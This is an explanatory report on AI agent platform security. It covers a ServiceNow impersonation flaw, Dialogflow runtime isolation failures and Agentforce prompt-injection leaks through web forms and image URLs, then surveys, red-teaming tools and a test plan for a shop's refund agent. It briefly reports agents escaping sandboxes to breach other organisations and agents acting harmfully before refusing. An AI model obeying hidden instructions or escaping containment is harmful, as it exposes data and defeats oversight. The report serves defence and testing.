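Employees often reach ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, through a messaging app such as Slack or Teams. ServiceNow must then check that the message comes from their company's own integration and identify the employee who sent it. According to AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, both checks were inadequate in the connections ServiceNow had added for outside AI agents. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-12420.

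Each integration authenticated with a secret, but ServiceNow shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot of any company where these integrations were active. The integrations matched the sender to an employee by email address alone, with no second factor such as a code from an authenticator app. An outsider with the secret and the team lead's email address could therefore act as the team lead without his password, bypassing the company's single sign-on.

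On its own, this flaw would have let an attacker do little more than send support staff misleading messages in a colleague's name. Virtual Agent's older workflows follow fixed paths, and its replies went to an address the attacker didn't control.

AI agents made the flaw far more serious. Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found it, discovered an internal workflow that would start any active agent the impersonated employee was allowed to use, even one the company had never offered in a chat channel. One of the sample agents that ServiceNow installed with the product could create records in any table. In his test, Costello impersonated an administrator and had this agent create an account with full administrator rights.

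The sample agent asked for confirmation before each change, but this approval step was not useful because ServiceNow accepted the answer from the same impersonated account without establishing who was approving.

Role masking could have limited the damage for an agent like the shop's. If the agent's permitted list had contained only the support and refunds roles, it couldn't have created an administrator, no matter who called it. It could still have paid refunds in the team lead's name.

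AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. By 30 October, ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts. It replaced the secret and removed the sample agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install new versions. Accounts differ on whether the flaw first appeared in version 5.0.24 or 5.0.26 of the AI agents application, but agree that 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 fix it. The Virtual Agent API needed a separate update.

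ServiceNow disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. An entry dated 14 January from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation, and The Hacker News also reported no evidence of attacks.

Costello calls ServiceNow's repairs "point-in-time fixes", because a company may have built its own integration that links accounts by email address alone. He recommends requiring a second factor, which involves both changing the setting and having the script that links the accounts carry out the check. The company can test this with two employee accounts in a copy of its system, by checking whether the integration will act for one of them given only an email address.

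He also advises switching off agents that nobody uses. ServiceNow's administration console flags those that have been idle for more than 90 days.

### Editing one agent to reach the others

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building chat and voice agents. Makers describe an agent's procedures in "playbooks", which can include Code Blocks, short Python programs that check input or call other systems. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that all agents with Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project ran this code in one Google-managed environment, with no effective separation between them. Code from one agent could replace a file that handled the Code Blocks of all of them.

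Suppose the shop had let a contractor edit a bot that only gave out opening hours. If both that bot and the refund agent used Code Blocks, the contractor could have read customers' live conversations with the refund agent and made it ask for their passwords, even without any permission on that agent.

The attacker needed permission to update playbooks on at least one agent with Code Blocks, so The Hacker News considers a malicious insider or a stolen developer account the realistic threat. Many people have that permission at a company that treats editing a bot as routine content work. As with Langflow's flows, anyone who could edit one of these playbooks could in effect run code.

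Varonis, which sells data-security software, found two related weaknesses in the same environment. The code had unrestricted internet access, so it could send data out even if the customer had set up VPC Service Controls, which Google designed to prevent data from being moved out of protected services. The code could also obtain a token for a Google-owned account, but the immediate risk was small because that account had few permissions.

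Varonis reported its findings in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June, without assigning a CVE number. Both companies say they know of no attacks, but an attack could have gone unnoticed because Google's logs didn't record the replaced file, and the console could show a harmless Code Block while the altered file kept running.

Customers can still search their Data Access logs for unexpected playbook updates, but a company that had left those logs off may have nothing to search.

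Google has fixed two other flaws that let Dialogflow users exceed their permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes a missing authorisation check in the function that imports playbooks. A signed-in user with certain roles could import a specially prepared playbook and potentially take over the whole project. Google patched this flaw, rated 9.4, on 15 March 2026.

The older flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), involved webhooks, which a Dialogflow agent uses to call other services. A developer with permission to edit webhooks could make them use the access token of Dialogflow's service agent to gain access to resources across the project. Google fixed it on its own servers in February 2025. Customers didn't have to install anything to fix either flaw.

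All three flaws let someone with limited rights over agents reach further into the project. An administrator who grants edit rights on one agent would reasonably expect those rights to apply only to that agent. Varonis doesn't explain how Google now separates the agents' code, so the shop would be safer keeping its refund agent in a different project from any bot that contractors edit. The shop can also check the separation by running the marker-file test between two harmless agents.

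### How customer data left Agentforce

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets visitors to a company's public website fill in a form without signing in, and saves each entry as a "lead", the record of a possible customer. When an employee later asks Agentforce to process the lead, the agent reads the visitor's text while it has access to other customer records.

If a visitor hides an instruction in the form, the agent may collect data from those records. It can then send the data out without an email tool by including an image in its answer. The employee's browser fetches the image automatically, and the requested web address can contain the data. Zenity traces this technique to researcher Johann Rehberger's June 2023 demonstration on a Bing agent. A gateway that checks tool calls wouldn't detect the request, because the browser makes it.

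Noma Security reported the first of these Agentforce flaws, ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4. Salesforce had a list of web domains to which Agentforce could send output, but one of them had expired, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Anyone who registered that domain could have received Agentforce data at an address Salesforce still trusted.

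Salesforce regained control of the domain and tightened its limits on where agents could send output. Apostol (2025), in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, reports that the patch was in place by 8 September 2025. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, the control, called Trusted URLs, works in the Salesforce web app by replacing any address that isn't on the company's list with a placeholder before the agent's answer appears, so the browser doesn't fetch it.

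In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had still been able to extract company data from both Agentforce and Copilot Studio through public forms. Salesforce and Microsoft released patches.

Zenity reported more flaws to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September as SalesBleed. The attacker again began with a Web-to-Lead form and needed no Salesforce account. This time the data went to an address that wasn't on the trusted list. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that Salesforce's check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so it failed to remove certain untrusted addresses.

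The employee didn't have to click anything. Antipov adds that Agentforce could report that it had blocked the content even though the data had already left.

In Zenity's test, the agent disclosed company names, deal sizes and email addresses. It had permission to read accounts as well as leads, and Zenity says an attacker could have used the hidden instruction to request any other data the agent's query tool could reach. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports Zenity's warning that the same risk exists wherever an agent reads outsiders' text, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data.

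In SalesBleed, data could also leak through Slack, which automatically fetches links to show a preview. Agentforce could also reply in a Slack conversation without asking the employee or clearly showing who had prompted the message. A stranger could therefore get the company's own agent to post a phishing message inside the company just by filling in a web form.

Salesforce made three changes:

- It corrected the address check. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, dates the confirmation of this fix to 19 August, while Poireault says Salesforce made it on 18 August.
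- It made Slack messages show who had initiated them, which Zenity confirmed on 20 August.
- It made Agentforce ask the user before posting to Slack by default. Zenity confirmed this final change on 21 September.

Salesforce's flaws have no CVE number in this case, and 三村 found no public sign that anyone had exploited them.

### Why the first fix didn't prevent SalesBleed

The 2025 fix controlled where data could go, but it didn't stop the agent from following a stranger's instructions. Once an address got past the filter, nothing else prevented the data from leaving. The employee's permissions didn't block the leak, because the employee was allowed to see the accounts. As 三村 points out, Trusted URLs is one layer of defence and doesn't prevent prompt injection.

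Correcting the filter fixes the flaw that Zenity found, but the agent still has to read what visitors write, and another mistake in the filter would expose the same data. The new confirmation in Slack lets a person stop a message even if the agent has followed a hidden instruction, provided that the person reads the message before approving it.

The shop could reduce its exposure by giving the agent that handles new leads no access to existing accounts. If an employee needs details of a lead and an existing account in one answer, ordinary code could fetch the single account that matches the lead. This would be less convenient than letting the agent search freely, but a hidden instruction could expose far less data.

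PromptArmor also recommends keeping the list of trusted addresses narrow, particularly by leaving out sites where anyone can post content, and blocking images unless an agent needs them. Salesforce can also replace sensitive details with placeholders before the model receives them. The automatic patterns cover names, email addresses and card numbers, among others, but not deal sizes, so an administrator would have to mark that field as sensitive. A test with invented records would show whether the masking applies to the agent in question.

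Salesforce also offers a prompt injection detector, which was still in beta when PromptArmor described it. PromptArmor warns that turning it on appears to let Salesforce train AI on the customer's data.

### Which flaws depended on deceiving the model

A perfectly robust model would never follow an instruction hidden in data. It would have stopped ForcedLeak and SalesBleed as the researchers demonstrated them, but none of the ServiceNow or Dialogflow flaws described above:

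| Flaw | What the attacker needed first | What was missing | Did it depend on deceiving the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, CVE-2025-12420 | The shared secret and an employee's email address | Proof that the caller was that employee | No |
| Dialogflow's shared environment | Edit rights on one agent with Code Blocks | Separation between agents' code | No |
| Dialogflow playbook import | An account with certain roles | An authorisation check on the import | No |
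| Dialogflow webhooks | Permission to edit webhooks | A limit on using the service agent's token | No |
| ForcedLeak | Access to a public form | Control of a domain on the trusted list | Yes |
| SalesBleed | Access to a public form | A reliable address check, and confirmation in Slack | Yes |

In ServiceNow's case, the model did carry out the attacker's request, but the platform had wrongly identified the attacker as an administrator, and administrators are allowed to create accounts. The model could not detect that error. In Dialogflow's shared environment, the attacker's code could post messages as the agent that the model had not written.

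Before they were patched in mid-2026, several agent runtimes, including Google's Agent Development Kit, accepted tool calls or approvals without checking their origin, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) and another NVD entry.

One platform can have both kinds of flaw. About two months before ServiceNow disclosed CVE-2025-12420, AppOmni described a prompt injection attack on ServiceNow's agents. The attack relied on default settings and tricked one agent into recruiting a more powerful one. A model that resisted prompt injection would have prevented that attack, but not the impersonation that CVE-2025-12420 allowed.

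The distinction affects what a company gains by changing models. Models varied widely in resistance in the Dynatrace experiments, so switching to a more resistant one could make another ForcedLeak much less likely. But a stranger with ServiceNow's shared secret could have impersonated the team lead whichever model the shop used, and a test using only hostile prompts wouldn't have revealed the problem.

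Severity scores don't show this difference. ServiceNow's flaw scored 9.3, while ForcedLeak and the playbook import flaw both scored 9.4. The scores are also a poor guide to who could attack, since the import flaw required an account with particular roles, while outsiders could exploit the other two.

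## Observation of deployed agents and surveys of organisations

Researchers found most of the flaws in ServiceNow, Google and Salesforce products by deliberately searching for them. The shop has limited time for testing, so it also needs to know which problems are common in the agents companies use. For example, if many companies leave agents running on their makers' accounts, it should check for that early. There is much less evidence about how common these problems are than about the flaws themselves.

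### Ten mistakes in Copilot Studio agents

In February 2026, Microsoft described ten "common agent misconfigurations" that its researchers see in Copilot Studio, and illustrated them with an imagined help desk agent. Someone in the support team connects the agent to a company database through an MCP tool, then turns off sign-in because only colleagues will use it. According to Microsoft, this agent has more than half of the ten problems.

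Two of the problems concern access. Makers share agents with the whole company, or let anyone who has the link use them without signing in. Microsoft says some makers turn off sign-in for testing or leave authentication "in its default state". The second explanation is puzzling because Microsoft says in the same post that authentication is on by default. Administrators can require sign-in for all agents in the organisation and limit how many people a maker can share an agent with.

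Four problems concern tools:

- Some agents send web requests directly and so skip the identity checks and rules that come with a connector.
- Some send email to outside mailboxes, or to whichever recipient the model chooses.
- Some keep MCP tools that they no longer need or that a maker copied from another agent.
- Some choose their own actions without any written instructions about their purpose.

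Adding instructions is probably the easiest of these repairs and also, judging by Jing's tests, the weakest.

The two credential problems are tools that run on the maker's account and keys that makers paste into the agent itself. The last two problems that Microsoft's searches flag concern ownership: published agents unused for 30 days, and agents whose owner's account is disabled. If the team lead left the shop, his refund agent might keep running with nobody responsible for it. Microsoft suggests quarantining such agents during a review, which lets a company check whether anyone still needs them before deleting them.

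Microsoft writes that readers "might be surprised how often agents like this exist", but it doesn't publish a frequency for any of the ten problems on its list. It runs the service, so it could presumably count them. Without those numbers, the shop can't use the list to decide which problem to check first.

### Counts of agents and their access

In an interview with TechNadu, BeyondTrust's Simon Maxwell-Stewart says that most organisations give Copilot Studio agents more permissions than they realise, and that most agents can choose their own actions and use connectors. He adds that companies often have no policy on which connectors an agent may combine, and don't consistently record what agents do with data. He blames this on all these controls being optional.

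He doesn't say how many companies or agents he looked at, or give a percentage for any of these claims, so the interview is best read as a specialist's impression of his field.

Nudge Security, which sells software for finding the apps and AI tools that employees use, publishes counts of AI agents in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026). According to Markovic, the counts come from anonymised data collected in the company's customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations had agents on at least two.

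Many of the agents were in products that a security team might not think of as agent platforms, such as Atlassian's Rovo and Zapier. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often an agent uses the OAuth permission or API key of the employee who set it up, or a connection that a whole team shares. The problem of borrowed access isn't limited to Copilot Studio. Nudge also warns that an agent may keep its access after its creator changes jobs.

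These figures are better evidence of how many agents companies have than of how many of those agents have too much access, which is described only as happening "often", without a percentage. The sample consists of Nudge's customers, who may have had more unapproved AI tools than other companies, or worried more about them. The counts also leave out any agents that Nudge's software can't detect.

Nudge also found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of organisations and at least one OpenAI integration in 67%. Most of these connections began when an employee clicked "allow" to let an AI tool read email, files or messages. The data then moves directly between cloud services, where tools that monitor the company's own network can't detect it. The permission lasts until someone revokes it, even if the employee no longer uses the tool.

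Attackers can exploit old permissions. Markovic recounts that in 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool owned by Salesloft, and used them to take Salesforce data from hundreds of companies. They didn't need to deceive a model or break into each company separately, because one supplier held tokens for all of them.

### Attackers who search for exposed secrets

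Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes confirmed abuse of credentials. Attackers used ARTEX, a framework of AI agents for penetration testing, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Developers sometimes accidentally publish such a secret with their code, and anyone who finds it can sign in as the application.

The attackers' agents then signed in as the compromised applications and acted inside the organisations that used them. According to *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026), Microsoft traced sign-ins with still-valid credentials to a single internet address, beginning on 28 October. In one case, the attackers took credentials and data from Azure Key Vaults and storage accounts and abused the victim's Azure AI services.

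A company can therefore store a key properly and still have it stolen. Suppose the shop keeps its refund key in a vault, and an old reporting program has permission to read that vault. If a developer publishes the program's secret, an attacker can sign in as the program and read the refund key. The shop would then have to cancel the secret and replace every key that the program could read.

This account gives no evidence of a flaw in an agent platform. The attackers used their own AI agents and stole secrets belonging to applications that may or may not have involved AI. They needed a valid secret that someone had left in public, and how far they got depended on the permissions of the application it opened.

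A day earlier, the security company Todyl had published research on a campaign from the same internet address, and Jones reports that Microsoft saw an overlap. The two reports shouldn't count as independent cases.

Microsoft had already described a related attack in October. *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service companies. The attack led to the abuse of application credentials across Microsoft 365 environments.

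By 25 November, Microsoft had named six groups that had abused the framework. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says the groups used it to speed up work they already did, including mapping networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. When attackers search faster, a company has less time to revoke a secret it has published by mistake.

### Attacks on self-hosted AI software

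Microsoft has also observed attacks on AI software that organisations host themselves. Cyber Security News describes three cases, each involving a different product.

In the first, intruders read database records belonging to LiteLLM, the gateway that holds companies' keys for AI providers. They also looked for rival cryptocurrency-mining programs on the machine, which suggests they wanted its computing power.

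The second case involved RAGFlow, software for building AI systems that answer questions from documents. Days after what may have been an initial probe, attackers ran code on the server and hid a program in the part of RAGFlow that handles model settings. Whenever an administrator set up an AI provider, the program could copy the API key. Replacing a stolen key without first removing the program would have exposed the new key too.

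In the third, attackers probably exploited a critical flaw in Kestra, a tool for running automated workflows.

These cases are closer to attacks on an agent platform than the GitHub searches are, but the intruders seem to have wanted keys and computing power, which they could have taken from many other kinds of server. None of the three accounts describes an attacker persuading an agent to misuse a tool.

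### The 88% survey

Surveys suggest that trouble with agents is far more common than these few cases indicate. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reports a ServiceNow poll of cybersecurity leaders about the previous year. Only 36% of them said they could contain an incident in under 24 hours.

ServiceNow's results for other countries are similar. IT Finanzmagazin's *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (2026) reports 92% for German companies, of which 28% contained the incident within 24 hours. Jagran's *भारतीय कंपनियों पर मंडरा रहा नया खतरा* (2026) also reports 92% for India, from a survey of 500 heads of security.

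The surveys are ServiceNow's own, and the company has a commercial interest in persuading customers that their agents need closer management. This is a reason to look carefully at the question respondents were asked, though it doesn't make their answers false.

Kelly's phrase "agent-related security incident" could cover a stolen customer database, an agent that emailed the wrong colleague, or a blocked attempt at prompt injection. Jagran doesn't define an incident either. Without a definition, the shop can't use the 88% figure to judge how likely an attack is, or even whether most of the incidents involved an attacker.

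The number of agents per company matters as well. In Germany, 54% of companies had between 100 and 999 agents and another 29% had more than 1,000, according to IT Finanzmagazin. These companies are evidently very different from Nudge's median customer with seven, or the two studies use different definitions of an agent. More agents mean more chances for at least one incident:

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − chance per agent)^number of agents

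If each agent had an independent 1% chance of an incident in a year, a company with seven agents would have about a 7% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 200 agents would have about an 87% chance. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that a figure near 88% could come from large companies in which almost every agent ran without an incident.

DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers a survey by another vendor, Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. The gap between its figure of half and the earlier 88% is too large to treat either as a measure of companies in general.

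ServiceNow's results also give reason to doubt companies' accounts of themselves. Half of the Indian security heads said their security arrangements for agents were established, yet only 18% of companies had a single system for monitoring all their agents. Worldwide, ServiceNow judged that 13% of companies had robust arrangements, based on five criteria, including accountability and audit readiness.

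Other surveys point to the same difficulty. In Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*, 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders claimed full visibility of their agents. Rubrik, the data-security company behind the survey, thinks even this figure is probably too high. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report from Palo Alto Networks. A company that struggles to retrace its agents' actions may miss real attacks and may blame an agent for something an employee did.

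### Why so few attacks are public

Surveys, vendors' data and confirmed attacks differ partly because they count different events. The shop's own agent could produce any of these:

| What happens | Would a survey include it? | Would data like Nudge's include it? | Would it become a public, confirmed attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on the team lead's credentials and nothing goes wrong | Probably not | Yes, if the software detects the agent | No |
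| The agent pays a customer who only asked about a refund | Perhaps | Only the agent, not the mistake | No |
| A hidden instruction causes a $480 refund and nobody notices | No | Only the agent, not the theft | No |
| An attacker uses a leaked key and the shop traces the payments | Yes | Not necessarily | Only if someone publishes the findings |

An internet scan for self-hosted platforms would have different gaps. It could count Langflow or n8n servers exposed to the internet, but it would miss those on internal networks. It also wouldn't normally show which credentials a server holds or whether anyone has stolen them.

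There is still little public evidence of attacks on agent platforms themselves. The clearest cases involve self-hosted software such as Langflow, where attackers have exploited several of the disclosed flaws. Vendors or outside observers said they knew of no exploitation of the ServiceNow impersonation flaw, Dialogflow's shared environment or SalesBleed.

The best-known incidents of 2026, in which an AI developer's own agents broke into other organisations, show that agents can cause serious harm, but not how often outsiders take over a company's customer-service agent. ServiceNow's security chief, Ben de Bont, cites these incidents as a warning, and Kelly describes OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped their sandboxes and breached other organisations, including Hugging Face.

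Attacks on managed platforms may really be rare, since attackers can often get in more easily with a secret left in public code. But companies would also struggle to recognise many of these attacks. Several platforms leave detailed logs off by default, and an agent using an employee's credentials appears in other systems' logs under that employee's name. A company that finds an attack may keep it private, and a vendor that fixes a flaw on its own servers may never learn whether anyone exploited it.

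## What testing tools cover and what each platform design adds to the test

The shop can't learn from surveys and attack reports whether a stranger could get a $480 refund out of its own agent, so it has to test that agent. Many testing tools exist, but each examines only part of the system, and buyers seem to lack an agreed standard for a thorough test. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the field's needs. Specifications for rigorous red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) came second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming.

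### Adversarial prompt testers

An adversarial prompt tester sends hostile messages to a model or an agent and scores the replies. It needs the target's address and a supply of prompts. Each probe in the free tool garak looks for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts, according to garak's *Vulnerability probes*. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, can also hold a longer conversation and adapt each message to the last reply.

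The main gap in testing tools is that they miss what an agent does outside its reply. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT can test what a model writes about using a tool but can't observe whether the agent used it. If the shop's agent paid $480 and then wrote that it couldn't help, a scorer that looks for refusals would record a pass. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out a harmful action before refusing it.

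Microsoft lets users add their own scorers to PyRIT, so a tester could write one that checks a test account at the payment provider. The tester has to do that work for each system the agent can change.

Promptfoo, another open-source testing tool, can also use an agent's traces. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* gives the example of a support agent that calls a refund tool without confirming who owns the account. The call appears in the trace even if the final answer looks harmless, and the tester can turn that failure into a permanent check. But the agent's software has to record its internal steps, and promptfoo can't reconstruct any that it leaves out. When tracing is on, promptfoo also gives its attack strategies a summary of the trace by default. An outside attacker wouldn't have that summary, so the tester should turn it off for a first pass.

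Prompt testers are good at finding systems that rely on the model to enforce permissions. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) demonstrates this with an application that gives the model each user's role and relies on it to apply the right restrictions. Administrators may use three tools and ordinary users only one, a weather lookup, but no code enforces the difference, so an ordinary user can persuade the model to use the other two.

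If code enforces the permissions, a passing result is harder to interpret. Promptfoo's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC) Plugin* generates requests that exceed the user's role and grades the answers. If the model declines them all, none reaches the payment system's own limit, so the test doesn't show whether that limit works.

### Agent benchmarks

A benchmark runs agents through a set of tasks and attacks in simulated systems so that models and defences can be compared. AgentDojo, released in 2024, became the usual starting point. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations of an ordinary task and a malicious one, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. After each run, ordinary code checks what happened, such as whether money moved, so misleading replies don't distort the results as they can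 with prompt testers.

AgentDojo's standard attacks don't change, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that adapts its attacks. A language model rewrites known attacks over several rounds, and its only feedback after each round is the number that succeeded. PIGuard, a filter for injected text, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

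Five defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, but only one of them, Progent, remained effective against AutoDojo. Progent restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, so it doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user let the agent choose what to do. The shop should therefore test "deal with this complaint" as well as "refund $40 on order 1182". Staff will probably write the vague kind of request more often.

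AutoDojo takes some of its tasks from *AgentDyn* (2026), which requires agents to change their plans as they work. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues is closer to a company's systems, with more than 50 simulated services, including Salesforce and PayPal. Benchmarks help customers choose a model or a defence, but they don't contain the customer's accounts, keys or gateway. A simulated Salesforce, for example, can't show which records an administrator opened to the shop's real agent.

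### Configuration checkers

A configuration checker compares an organisation's settings with a list of known mistakes. It sends no prompts, so it can cover hundreds of agents quickly. Maester, a set of automated checks for Microsoft products, includes one for Copilot Studio. Maester's *AI agents should avoid using author (maker) authentication for tools* describes this check, which flags connector tools that use the maker's account and advises switching them to user authentication.

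Maester rates this problem as medium severity based on the setting alone, regardless of what the maker's account can do. A weather lookup and a refund tool therefore get the same rating, although the refund tool could cost the shop far more. Someone has to look up the account's permissions before deciding which tool to fix first.

Microsoft's searches in Defender include one for MCP tools that use maker credentials and another for dormant connections that still use those credentials. A company that checked only ordinary connectors could miss both.

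A clean result means only that the settings look right. The payment system may still fail to enforce the junior employee's $50 limit after the tool starts using her account, and a checker for Copilot Studio wouldn't find a copy of the refund key in a script on a developer's laptop.

### Analysers of roles and policies

A policy analyser, such as AWS's automatic check of Cedar rules, works out what a set of permissions allows without making any calls. It needs only the rules and the list of tools, but it can't check whether the rules set the limit the shop intended.

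The same approach works for roles. Unit 42 applied it by reading the policy in the AgentCore starter toolkit. The tester needs to know the permissions of every role the agent can use indirectly, such as the roles of code interpreters.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose the shop splits refunds between two agents. A complaints agent reads customers' messages and can pay a refund only after approval. An approval agent can approve refunds but can't pay them. The complaints agent adds a summary of each case to a queue that the approval agent reads.

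An instruction hidden in a complaint could end up in the summary and cause the approval agent to approve $480, which the complaints agent would then pay, even though each agent looks safe on its own.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such pairs from their permissions:

1. Arrange the company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments below it, and label the sensitive parts.
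2. List what each agent can read, write and approve.
3. Find every pair of agents that "meet", either because one can write something that the other can read or because they can message each other directly.
4. Score how far apart in the tree the pair's permissions reach. If the score meets a threshold that the company has chosen, link the two agents.
5. Follow the links. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach this way.

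The score rests on the distance between two systems:

distance = sensitivity ÷ 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both systems, counting the top of the tree as 0. Sensitivity is the higher of the two systems' values, which range from 1 to 2. When two agents share a queue, their score is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read.

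Suppose the complaints agent can also write customer notes, which belong to Support, and the approval agent can read payment records, which belong to Finance. If the two departments share only the top of the tree, D is 0. With a sensitivity of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 ÷ 2, or 0.875. If the shop puts both departments under an Operations branch, D is 1 and the distance falls to about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the analysis would link the agents only in the first case, even though the risk to the refunds is the same in both. A low threshold therefore suits a small company with few departments.

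Parisel then sets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may span more than a chosen limit, the company must have explicitly allowed every link, and no linked agents may form a forbidden combination. One such combination is an agent that can influence whoever approves its own requests, which is the shop's problem. The other two are an approver that can influence the agent using its approval, and linked agents that together reach systems the company wants to keep apart.

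An invented company in the paper has a pair of agents much like the shop's. One writes evidence to a review queue, and the other reads it and decides whether to release something to the first. Each agent's reach is about 0.22, well below the limit of 0.5, so a check on individual agents would pass them both, but the check for combinations flags them.

The computation is easy, taking at most 950,000 comparisons for 20 agents with 50 permissions each. Keeping the inputs accurate is much harder, because somebody has to record which approvals allow which actions and which agents can communicate with each other.

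The method also doesn't account for timing or the state of a workflow, so some flagged paths may be impossible in practice. It measures no distance between reading and deleting in the same system. The score for agents that share a queue leaves out what the second agent can write, so an approval agent with few reading rights could score too low. Parisel hasn't tried the method on a real company. The shop could use it to choose which pairs of agents to test, but not to declare the others safe.

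### What each design adds

| Platform design | What to test | A failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools use the maker's credentials | Have two end users with different rights make the same request | The junior employee gets what only the team lead may have |
| The agent has its own role | Map everything the role reaches, including code interpreters and other agents, then try a sample | The role opens something the task doesn't need |
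| A gateway checks tool calls | Search for routes around it, such as leftover keys, tools inside the agent's code and open network paths | The payment provider accepts a call that the gateway never saw |
| Tool descriptions can change | Save the approved text, compare it with what the agent receives, and repeat the tests after each change | New text takes effect without a review |
| Agents share a runtime | Leave a harmless marker with one agent and look for it from a second | The second agent finds the marker |
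| Investigators rely on logs | Make a known $1 refund, then ask someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct it from the record | They can't tell who asked, which agent acted or whose credential it used |

Many agents need several of these tests. A Copilot Studio agent that uses an outside MCP tool with maker credentials needs at least the tests for credentials, descriptions and logs. For an AgentCore agent from the starter toolkit, testers need to map its role and, if it has a gateway, look for ways to bypass the gateway. On a self-hosted platform, testers should assume that agents share a runtime until they have shown that the agents don't.

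Configuration checkers can find maker credentials, policy analysers can help map a role, and a prompt tester can repeat attacks after a description changes. None of the tools described above will find a forgotten key on a laptop, look for a marker from a second agent or judge whether a log makes sense to an investigator. Dialogflow's shared environment and the missing Purview records were failures of these kinds, so the shop has to set aside time for manual work.

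### Eighteen cases for the shop's agent

To turn the table into a test plan, the shop can start by counting the agent's tools, the sources of text that can influence it, and its users. The agent has three tools: one reads a customer's order, one refunds it, and one emails the buyer after looking up the address from the order number. The three sources of text are what an employee types, what a customer writes in a complaint, and the description of the email tool, which an outside company supplies. The two users are the junior employee and the team lead.

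3 tools × 3 sources of text × 2 users = 18 cases

Each case concerns the same $480 order, which isn't in the junior employee's queue. In one case, she is signed in and a complaint contains a hidden instruction for the agent to refund the order.

The agent should do as asked in only three of the 18 cases, when the team lead himself types the request, and refuse in the other 15. Without those three cases, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

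Complaints, which reach the agent as tool output, count separately from tool descriptions because models react to the two differently. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed identical hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through the output and 6.8% through the description. For most of the 13 models, testing the output alone missed little, but a tester can't know in advance whether the shop's model is one of them.

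Changing the platform or the set-up changes the count:

| Set-up | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| The shop writes all its tool descriptions and outsiders can't change them | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| The platform adds a memory that lasts between conversations | 3 × 4 × 2 | 24 |
| The shop adds the courier's tracking tool, whose results are a new source of text | 4 × 4 × 2 | 32 |
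| The agent works overnight under its own account | 3 × 2 × 1 | 6 |

The overnight agent has the fewest test cases because nobody types anything and only one account is involved, but it isn't necessarily the safest, since no one is there to notice a mistake.

Changing the tools' credentials changes what should stop each attack, but the test still has 18 cases. If the tools use the signed-in employee's account, the order database and the payment system should refuse all nine of the junior employee's cases, regardless of the model's output. The tester can confirm this by making one direct call for each of the three tools under her account and running the agent once to check that it uses her credentials.

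The team lead's six hostile cases are harder to stop because he has permission to do everything the attacker wants. The $500 gateway rule doesn't help, since $480 is below the limit. In these cases, the shop depends on the model or on a stricter check, such as requiring him to confirm the order number and amount.

If the tools use the team lead's credentials for everyone, the junior employee's nine cases are no longer protected either, so all 15 depend on the model and any checks the tools make.

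### How often to repeat each case

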